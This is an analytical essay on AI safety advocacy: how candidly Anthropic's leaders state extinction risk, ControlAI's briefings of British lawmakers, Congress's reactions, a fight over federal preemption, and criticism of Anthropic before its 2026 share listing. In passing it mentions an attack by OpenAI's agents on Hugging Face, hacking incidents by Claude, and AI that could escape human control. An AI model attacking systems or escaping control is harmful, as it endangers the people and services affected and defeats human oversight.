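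Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others after Shlegeris and Yudkowsky disputed it. Bensinger apologised for sounding as if he were criticising everyone at Open Philanthropy, and called his original post sloppy. But he did not accept Alexander's quotations as an answer. He was asking whether the public could learn how dangerous the situation is from Anthropic's *average* statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it. Amodei had given his 25 per cent figure because an interviewer asked for it on stage. Anthropic had not put a warning on its front page or asked people to write to Congress.

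This argument is different from the one Bensinger started with, and better. A company can bury a warning that its chief executive sincerely believes, and most of the public will never hear it. But a company's announcements are mostly about its products, whatever its leaders believe, so the lack of a banner on Anthropic's website is poor evidence that anyone is concealing a belief. Bensinger was really arguing that people who build something so dangerous have a duty to raise the alarm. Neither he nor Alexander offered a measure of prominence, such as a count of how many of Anthropic's posts and testimonies in a year mention extinction, weighted by audience.

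### Comparing one speaker's words to two audiences

Bensinger had misjudged someone's beliefs before. He concluded from the philosopher William MacAskill's short, critical review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book that MacAskill wasn't very worried and thought the leading companies were sensible. Shlegeris pointed out that the review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". As he understood it, MacAskill put that risk at perhaps 5 per cent, considered this far too high, and thought the companies were reckless. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. People who think the risk is far higher than 5 per cent can easily assume that someone who believes that figure is hiding their fear.

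A fairer test is to compare one person's answers to the same question from two audiences. Amodei is the best candidate in this exchange, because Bensinger quotes Amodei's remarks to lawmakers and Alexander quotes remarks Amodei made elsewhere.

| Audience | What prompted him | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| An interviewer on stage, 2025 | A direct question | A 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
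| Readers of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 | His own decision to write | It would be "absurd" to say there is nothing to worry about |
| Lawmakers | A statement on AI policy | Long-term risks are "abstract and distant", so it may be best to address nearer ones first, as practice |

He sounds much calmer in the last row, but some of the difference has an innocent explanation. The wording seems to come from written testimony he gave the Senate in July 2023, so he may have become more worried by 2025. He was also advising lawmakers on what to do rather than estimating a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster could sincerely believe that governments should practise on easier problems.

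The 25 per cent figure is also vague, because "really, really badly" could cover both a catastrophe from misaligned AI and a permanent dictatorship. Shlegeris believes that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 per cent, and Alexander thinks Amodei worries a good deal about dictatorship. If Amodei told one audience 25 per cent and another 5 per cent, he might be answering different questions.

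Bensinger objected to the word "distant", saying that Amodei expects very powerful AI far sooner than it implies. If Amodei was telling other people in 2023 that such systems might be only a few years away, he gave the senators a misleading idea of how much time they had. That would be a candour gap about timing, which anyone could check against his interviews from the same months. The quotations don't show that he hid from lawmakers how likely he thought a disaster was.

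## What safety groups tell lawmakers

Soares and his critics were mostly guessing how politicians react to talk of extinction. The campaign group ControlAI has since kept a count of how lawmakers respond. Its staff tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone, then ask them to sign a public statement. Other groups start with something lawmakers already worry about, such as competition with China or children's safety.

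### ControlAI's briefings

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez (2025), describes the group's first months of meetings in the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. She offered them a 45-minute briefing and asked them to support ControlAI's statement, and one in three did.

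The statement begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

When ControlAI first showed some MPs and parliamentary staff the statement it wanted lawmakers to sign, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers from several parties had signed. Those who had predicted otherwise worked in Parliament and had no obvious reason to mislead her, so this is good evidence that even well-informed people can overestimate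 how badly politicians will react to a blunt message.

However, the statement lawmakers sign is milder than ControlAI's own position. A lawmaker who signs it acknowledges that experts have warned of extinction, which is easier than predicting extinction in their own name. García Martínez thought that a policy adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to say "AI poses an extinction risk", so she gave lawmakers the list of people who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let them read the names. Morris's model could explain why this would work. A campaigner would have warned of extinction whatever the evidence, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sell the technology they are warning about. When some parliamentarians replied that company heads were only hyping their products, García Martínez pointed to Geoffrey Hinton and to employees who had given up shares to speak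 out.

The statement also leaves out ControlAI's main demand, a ban on developing superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who now runs the group's American work, accused others in 2023 of campaigning for what was achievable while keeping quiet about what they really wanted. ControlAI is open about its goal elsewhere, and García Martínez says she talked to lawmakers more directly about a ban as they came to understand the issue. Even so, ControlAI, the group that objects most to tactical messages, began with a request that a cautious backbencher could accept.

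### The lawmakers who agreed to meet

The share of politicians who signed on to ControlAI's campaign after a briefing rose over time. lgonza and a co-author calculated that by May 2026 it was about 48.5 per cent, excluding politicians who had already backed the campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

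This rate does not show how a typical lawmaker would respond. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, and only later relied on writing to strangers. ControlAI (2026) says it approached every British lawmaker. lgonza puts their number at about 1,400, and García Martínez had briefed 126 of them in person by February 2026, about one in eleven. The others include some who never read the email and some who read it and thought the subject absurd.

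The people she met also changed. She found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed, and almost half of about 160 had signed a year later, then roughly 60 per cent of the later group must have signed, unless many from the first group changed their minds. ControlAI used much the same message throughout, so the improvement probably came from better practice, news about AI, friendlier audiences and the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names on the list.

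Most of the lawmakers García Martínez met had hardly thought about AI, so they were probably forming an opinion rather than revealing a hidden one, even though the change looks like the sudden one Kuran's theory predicts.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. The table gives four of the campaigns, with annual rates worked out from the published totals.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters a year | Supporters a year per staff member |
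|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on AI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

lgonza concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns, though it had begun without contacts, celebrities or an established organisation behind it. The figures support a weaker claim. Zero Hour may have been just as efficient, depending on whether one or two people did its parliamentary work. ControlAI's total also includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about as many peers as MPs. It recruited roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year, on an issue that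 voters and newspapers already cared about.

The comparison shows that a campaign can talk about extinction and still recruit at a respectable speed. It can't show whether a milder statement would have done better, because ControlAI used only one statement. Researchers could test this by giving every lawmaker the same briefing and then choosing at random which of two statements to offer each of them. If the extinction statement won over 48 per cent of lawmakers and a milder one won over 68 per cent, researchers would need about 90 lawmakers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the milder one won over only 58 per cent, they would need nearly 400 in each. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide by March 2026, so it could have detected a large advantage for milder wording but not a modest one.

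### From signatures to laws

A politician can sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and still see no reason to legislate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. lgonza found no other serving legislator anywhere who had signed such a warning before ControlAI's campaign. A year after signing, Lieu co-chaired the House of Representatives' task force on AI, and *Politico* asked him about regulating the most advanced models. He said that fear of them might be justified, but that he "would need something beyond that to do legislation", as quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He wanted to know what harm a law would prevent. By September 2026 he was promoting a bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems.

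García Martínez learned something similar when a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know". She now raises practical steps earlier in the meeting. A warning and a modest proposal can evidently go together, as one of Christiano's readers argued in 2023.

Some of ControlAI's supporters have done much more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI to draft an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI models to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

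That is not far below the 93 MPs and peers who had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May. The two lists may not contain the same people, and the letter came out a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to the subject. Still, the comparison suggests that asking for a ban did not deter most potential supporters.

The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI has mostly won over backbenchers, who can embarrass a government but can't make its policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI, so the group's success in Parliament had not yet given it the kind of access that companies have. The figures don't show that ministers refused to see ControlAI because it was blunt, since it mainly sought out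 backbenchers and did brief the prime minister's office.

ControlAI made a stronger request in Canada than in Britain. Its Canadian statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 30 MPs and senators have backed it, according to the AI Governance Tracker. One employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. If all the supporters came from those meetings, the rate was close to the one in three that ControlAI achieved in Britain at a similar stage. The two countries differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but there is no sign here that demanding a ban loses much support.

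### What changed minds in Congress

American politicians have become much more willing to talk about catastrophe from AI. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, Zephaniah Roe counted about 20 members of Congress who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI is AI that can match people at most mental work. The count included some members, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, whose only worry was that China might build AGI first. On 19 November 2026, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* reported that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

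These counts measure different things, so they don't show an eightfold increase. Both relied on AI models to find and grade politicians' statements. Amram checked the grades of almost every senator but was less thorough with the House. Still, 42 of 100 senators is enough that some grading errors would not change the overall conclusion.

ControlAI deserves only a little of the credit. Events probably did more, starting with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. In about nine months, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, and it now puts its total at over 100 members and staff since mid-2025.

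Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought a blunt warning from inside the industry. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the resignation was the main reason Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Cruz had treated AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, so if the report is right, a warning about extinction helped persuade someone cautious advocates might have thought they could not win over.

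The same week, a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Careful groups fear this reaction. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly to save their own staff the work of learning about the subject.

The panic did not quickly produce a law. Republican leaders planned no broad legislation before the November elections, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president, Donald Trump, who still opposed regulation. Blunt warnings can get politicians' attention, but those who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. Even before Coxon resigned, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported that Sanders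 wanted to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said "we need AI to flourish" but was Lieu's partner on the kill-switch bill, so politicians who talk optimistically about AI may still support a strict safety measure.

### Security and competition with China

Many advocates in Washington now talk about national security and China, which might be a response to those in power. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with little interest in AI safety, and governments soon changed their language. That February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If safety groups followed this change, we would expect their older texts to be about extinction or loss of control, and their newer ones to be about security and competition instead.

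ControlAI's language is hard to explain as a response to Trump's election. The group began asking British lawmakers to support its campaign in September 2024, before the election, and its statement mentions both national security and extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation still mentioned existential risk in a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, long after such language had gone out of favour at the White House.

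*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Min, describes a meeting at which Mark Beall warned that America could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress neglected national security. Beall is a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. At the same meeting Eli Crane, a Republican congressman, asked the experts whether the race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". As at Soares's dinner, the politician raised the bigger fear, though Beall may have raised it too, since the account gives only a sentence of what he said.

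In 2025 Beall testified at a House hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Observers had expected a routine session on competition with China, but a passage quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* calls it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that the Democrat Jill Tokuda told Beall his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face". She then asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their own systems. The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of the committee's members.

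Beall used a hearing about China to talk about loss of control. A group can tailor its subject to get invited without creating a candour gap, as long as the speaker still raises the group's main worry.

Crawford and Guthrie already believed that AI would become very powerful, and concluded that America should beat China to it. An advocate who tells such people that AI is vital to national security may persuade them to oppose any slowdown, if that is the only part of the message they remember. Security arguments work best for measures that appeal both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who want to beat China, such as protecting models from theft, and are riskier when used to argue for a pause.

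These few examples suggest that groups have added the language of security without giving up their older warnings. But ControlAI and Beall are unusually outspoken, and a quieter group might have changed more. A fairer test would compare each safety group's 2025 submission to the White House's consultation on its AI Action Plan with what that group told the government in 2023. Even then, a group that wrote more about China might have been responding to real progress by Chinese companies.

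### The campaign against the Great American AI Act

In 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would have got *preemption*, meaning that the federal law would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

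In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. Two years later, he proposed a federal safety law.

Prominent safety groups rejected the deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht reports that the advertisements focused on preemption and did not mention the draft's safety measures. They linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

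Leicht infers two reasons for this. First, he thinks the group and its allies wanted to defeat a premature compromise quickly because they expected a better deal later, as states were passing laws and voters were paying more attention to AI. Second, in 2025 they had joined a very broad alliance to stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. It included trade unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk.

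If Leicht is right about the alliance, the group was protecting its relationship with other campaigners, rather than with an AI company, an official or a donor. Allies can influence what an organisation says in public as much as funders can, and they are harder to replace during a campaign. The advertisements also lacked the timidity Soares complained about. They were alarming, but about dangers most voters already recognised.

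Leicht has his own views on the dispute. He says he liked the draft and wanted safety groups to take it more seriously, and his essay argues that donors should fund a wider range of organisations. But he accepts that the group's tactics were reasonable and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who considers a compromise on safety will remember what happened to Trahan.

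The group could also have opposed preemption on safety grounds. California's SB 53 was already in force, and a state can tighten its rules without waiting for a divided Congress. Someone who feared extinction might sensibly refuse to trade that freedom for a single federal law that a later Congress could weaken. But the advertisements, as Leicht describes them, did not include this argument. Voters would not have learned from them that the draft contained safety rules, or that people worried about extinction disagreed about whether to accept it.

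The group's letter to Senate leaders that September asked for binding federal standards, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its fears from everyone or opposed to federal legislation in general. It seems to have chosen its subject to suit the audience, talking to senators about catastrophe and to voters about murdered children. Its response to a bill that has similar safety rules but leaves stronger state laws in place will be a better guide to its motives. If preemption was its real objection, it should support such a bill and discuss safety in its advertisements.

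It has a stake in these fights because, according to Leicht, it is connected to Public First, a network of political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. In a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, Public First backed Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, and a rival network called Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost, despite the $19 million that Leicht says was spent on his behalf. Leicht thinks such contests frighten candidates away from the subject of AI altogether, and that congressional leaders have begun advising members not to take a position on it.

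He also notes that when Anthropic decided to spend on politics, it could choose from only a few established groups with credible political operatives. As more money comes in from AI company employees, the groups that already have such operatives will find it easiest to raise money. Donors who would have preferred a deal like Trahan's may find no experienced organisation to argue for one.

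## Criticism of Anthropic before its stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and many of the new donors Leicht expects work there. AI safety organisations had three obvious occasions to criticise the company in the nine months before the listing. Anthropic weakened its own safety policy in February, its draft of a law for Congress leaked in October, and in November it offered its shares to the public while warning that this kind of technology might escape human control. Anthropic hires from these organisations, and some of them rely on it for access. If closeness to a company discourages criticism, they should have said little on these three occasions.

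### What critics stood to lose

Anthropic could end METR's access to its offices at any time. People at other organisations had friends and former colleagues at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, for example, had both moved there from Open Philanthropy. A young researcher who attacked the company in public might also lose the chance of a well-paid job there.

The prospect of large donations was newer. Stan reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This is a projection from a model rather than a pledged sum. It depends on two stock market listings, and only Anthropic's had happened by late November. The figure also covers donations to all causes, but if 5 per cent went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, more than Manifund expected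 it to receive from all its funders in 2026.

Anthropic is also giving away stock. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a 5 per cent contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 per cent of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. AI safety organisations may get little of this, but they have an obvious reason to hope for some of it.

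It is harder to say what safety organisations would have to do to get the staff's money. Leicht calls the range of views among these donors "astounding". Some want companies to keep their most advanced models in-house, while others think that only gradual public release can make AI safe. Some want the government to recognise the companies as responsible stewards, and others want it to nationalise them. Many AI company staff also want to slow down, as Samuel Marks wrote after Jacob Coxon resigned. Criticising Anthropic would therefore put off some of the company's employees and attract others.

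If the hope of donations was discouraging criticism of Anthropic, critics should have grown quieter as the listing approached and donations became more likely. METR should have been an exception, because it turns away donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

### The February change to the scaling policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to include a promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if the company could not give enough assurance that its next models would be safe. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026.

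Without the promise to pause, Anthropic could still choose to do so, but outsiders could no longer accuse it of breaking its word if it carried on. Those who had recommended responsible scaling policies as the realistic alternative to a pause had the most reason to object. Evan Hubinger had defended such policies in 2023 as "pauses done right".

The Center for AI Safety did object to Anthropic's removal of a safety commitment, but mildly. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives the argument for the change, that a company keeping such promises alone would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter replies that this creates a "vicious cycle", in which each company that loosens its commitments speeds up the race and gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. The heading of a copy for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety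 Commitment*, calls the commitment "core", but the change was not the newsletter's main story, as the "also" suggests.

Their main story was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which may explain the restraint. People who admired Anthropic for refusing the military's demands may not have wanted to attack the company in the same week, or may have had less attention for a policy change.

The harshest criticism came from outside the field. Heidy Khlaaf works at the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the harm that AI already does. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". She had never thought much of the policy, because she believed it focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on everyday errors and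 misuse, so she lost nothing she valued when it changed. People who had hoped the policy would prevent a disaster seem to have sounded less angry than she did, though they had more reason to be.

Nathan Calvin of Encode returned to the subject months later, in October, and the Future of Life Institute did so in November. Both included it in a longer list of complaints.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request for a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards. The federal rules would also have overridden some state AI safety laws.

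Advocates disliked the trade. Calvin thought the draft set an enormously high bar for blocking a model, and that some of its language seemed intended to stop states from blocking one themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others, but he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

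Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Cimino agreed to rewrite the language on preemption to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own models. He did not promise to rewrite the language on the government's power to block models. He said the bar for using that power must not be so high that the government never used it, but that courts should guard against abuse. He compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals.

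Mowshowitz thought this comparison revealed the problem. Regulators weigh ordinary dangers against ordinary benefits, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control over AI. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing in court. He also pointed out that the developer would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He concluded that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first, though he also took the danger of government abuse seriously.

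A third objection was to the threshold for action. According to the headline of *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026), the model would have to be "poised to kill more than 50 people". Cimino said this callous-sounding threshold came straight from California law. SB 53, which Encode had campaigned for, uses the same number. Mowshowitz accepted that such thresholds had always been a compromise, and argued that events like the attack on Hugging Face had since made a lower one easier to win. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the number.

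This episode is evidence that advocates are not generally timid. They criticised the draft immediately and in detail, and Anthropic conceded one important point within a week. But the draft was unusually easy to criticise because it had leaked, so advocates could read it without special access and attack it without breaking a confidence.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin then asked, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the broader question of what Anthropic even *is*. He listed nine things that he found hard to reconcile with a company that wanted AI development to go more slowly.

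| Calvin's complaint | Dario Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for slower progress |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude leading 26 per cent of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | The same |
| The February change to the scaling policy | Needed for flexibility |
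| A weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents of hacking by Claude, which Anthropic later walked back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| The draft bill | The same |

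Amodei replied at length under his own name. He said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises industry standards by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He gave his own list of decisions that he said had been good for safety and commercially costly, including support for SB 53, strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of the Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

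This argument is about costly signals, which Helen Toner's paper used to assess Anthropic in 2023. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had given up a good deal through these decisions, but thought that other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. The reply is least convincing on the scaling policy. A promise to stop regardless of what others do is a costly signal because it removes flexibility, so a company that needs that flexibility back can no longer send the signal.

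Amodei also praised Calvin's investigative work and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". A year earlier, OpenAI had sent Calvin a subpoena. Anthropic had little to lose by being polite three weeks before it sold its shares, when a public row with a safety campaigner would have looked bad. Still, other groups considering whether to criticise Anthropic could see that Encode had done so in detail and received a courteous answer.

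But Encode is a campaign group and does not test Anthropic's models. It had been on the same side as Anthropic over SB 53, so Calvin was risking a useful alliance but not Encode's ability to do its work.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

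The Center for AI Safety led the campaign against Anthropic, but its press release made the campaign sound more spontaneous than it was. In that release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the statement criticising Anthropic, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the Center.

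The website displays 92 names, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of AI safety organisations who signed include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and the heads of two PauseAI groups. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed too. The best known is Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement under the name Beff Jezos. None of the 92 gives Anthropic as a current or former employer.

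The charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while building it is largely accurate. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Amodei's advice from September that such work "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". It contrasts this with the statement in Anthropic's share filing that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code. Tegmark also accused Anthropic of wearing "two faces", one in public and one in private, but apart from a leaked 2023 investor presentation, the evidence on the same page comes from documents Anthropic published or from METR's public report. Amodei had also publicly explained in October why he thought a safety company should be at the frontier, though Tegmark considers this reasoning disastrous.

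It is wrong to say that Anthropic changed its scaling policy "quietly", since the press covered the change in February, Khlaaf called it a "strategic announcement", and the Center's own newsletter discussed it. The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge. The leaked draft supports it, as does the Future of Life Institute's complaint that Anthropic would not back California's 2024 safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. But Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

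Soares made a more careful case the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He admitted that he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He was confident only that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He also gave an example of what he called slimy communication. In September, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon's criticism had been aimed mainly at Anthropic. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

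Hubinger had said yes that month in almost the same words Cooper used, and Amodei himself had given a figure of 25 per cent in 2025. Amodei may have been thinking of a narrower danger this time, but television viewers would have come away less worried than readers of his staff's posts.

### Why some groups did not sign

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said that "numerous" organisations agreed with the statement in private but would not sign because they feared for their relationships or their funding. If he is right, this is a clear case of the candour gap. But he named no organisation and described no threat from Anthropic or any funder. The claim is also convenient for someone collecting signatures, because it allows any organisation that did not sign to be counted as a silent supporter. People often soften a refusal by saying they agree with the cause, and an organiser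 may think they agree more than they do.

He could hardly have named them without betraying their confidence, but he could have published how many organisations the Center approached, how many declined and what reasons they gave. The sign-up form required a full name. An anonymous option, like the one on "Pacing the Frontier", would have shown whether many people agreed with the statement but were afraid to say so publicly.

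Hendrycks himself has ties to Anthropic's competitors. He became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 and an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, in 2024, each for a token salary of one dollar a year. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed the statement. Hendrycks's salaries give him little financial motive, and the case against Anthropic rests on documents that anyone can check. But some organisations may have wondered why a statement about a race between several companies condemned only one. According to the website, the reason is that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a reasonable ground for singling Anthropic out as hypocritical, but not for singling it out as dangerous.

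The mixture of signatories may also have deterred some groups from signing. Hendrycks saw the mixture as a strength and said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". But a policy group that regularly argues against accelerationists might not want its name next to Verdon's, particularly if it suspected that he objected more to Anthropic's support for regulation than to its speed.

The wording may also have changed late. On a page published the same day, the Future of Life Institute quotes the statement as ending with a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which does not appear in the published text. The Institute was probably quoting a draft. If organisations saw that draft when they were deciding, some may have turned down a more political statement than the one published.

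Others may have disagreed. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed", but first grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and that it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Someone who believed these three points could worry a great deal about self-improving AI and still refuse to say that Anthropic is simply not a safe company.

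People also decline to sign statements they agree with when no company is involved. The alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq and others circulated a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mostly to researchers outside the leading companies. According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, some recipients agreed that a ban would be desirable but would not sign. Hendrycks could therefore be right that people agree in private without giving public support, but wrong about why.

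None of the absent organisations seems to have said publicly why it did not sign. The closest Anthropic has come to an answer so far is Amodei's reply to Calvin.

### Who spoke, and what they depended on

The table compares seven organisations. Staff at a group marked "None known" may still have commented on social media or in private.

| Organisation | Main sources of money | Need for Anthropic's cooperation | February policy change | October bill | November statement |
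|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Grants, some of them from Open Philanthropy | Low | Criticised it at the time | None known | Organised it |
| Future of Life Institute | A very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 | Low | Criticised it in November | Criticised it in November | Three leaders signed |
| MIRI | Donations and past Open Philanthropy grants | Low | None known | None known | President signed |
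| ControlAI | Donations | Low | None known | None known | Two leaders signed |
| Encode | Donations and grants | Low | Criticised it in October | Criticised it at the time | Not on the displayed list |
| METR | Foundations and individuals | High | None known | None known | Not on the displayed list |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Moderate | None known | None known | Not on the displayed list |

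Criticism of Anthropic grew louder as the listing approached. If the hope of donations were silencing people, we would expect it to have grown quieter. The Center for AI Safety described a vicious cycle in February and called Anthropic unsafe in November, when the company's employees were about to become rich. This only shows that the prospect of donations did not silence the groups that spoke. They also had more to criticise after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the leaked bill.

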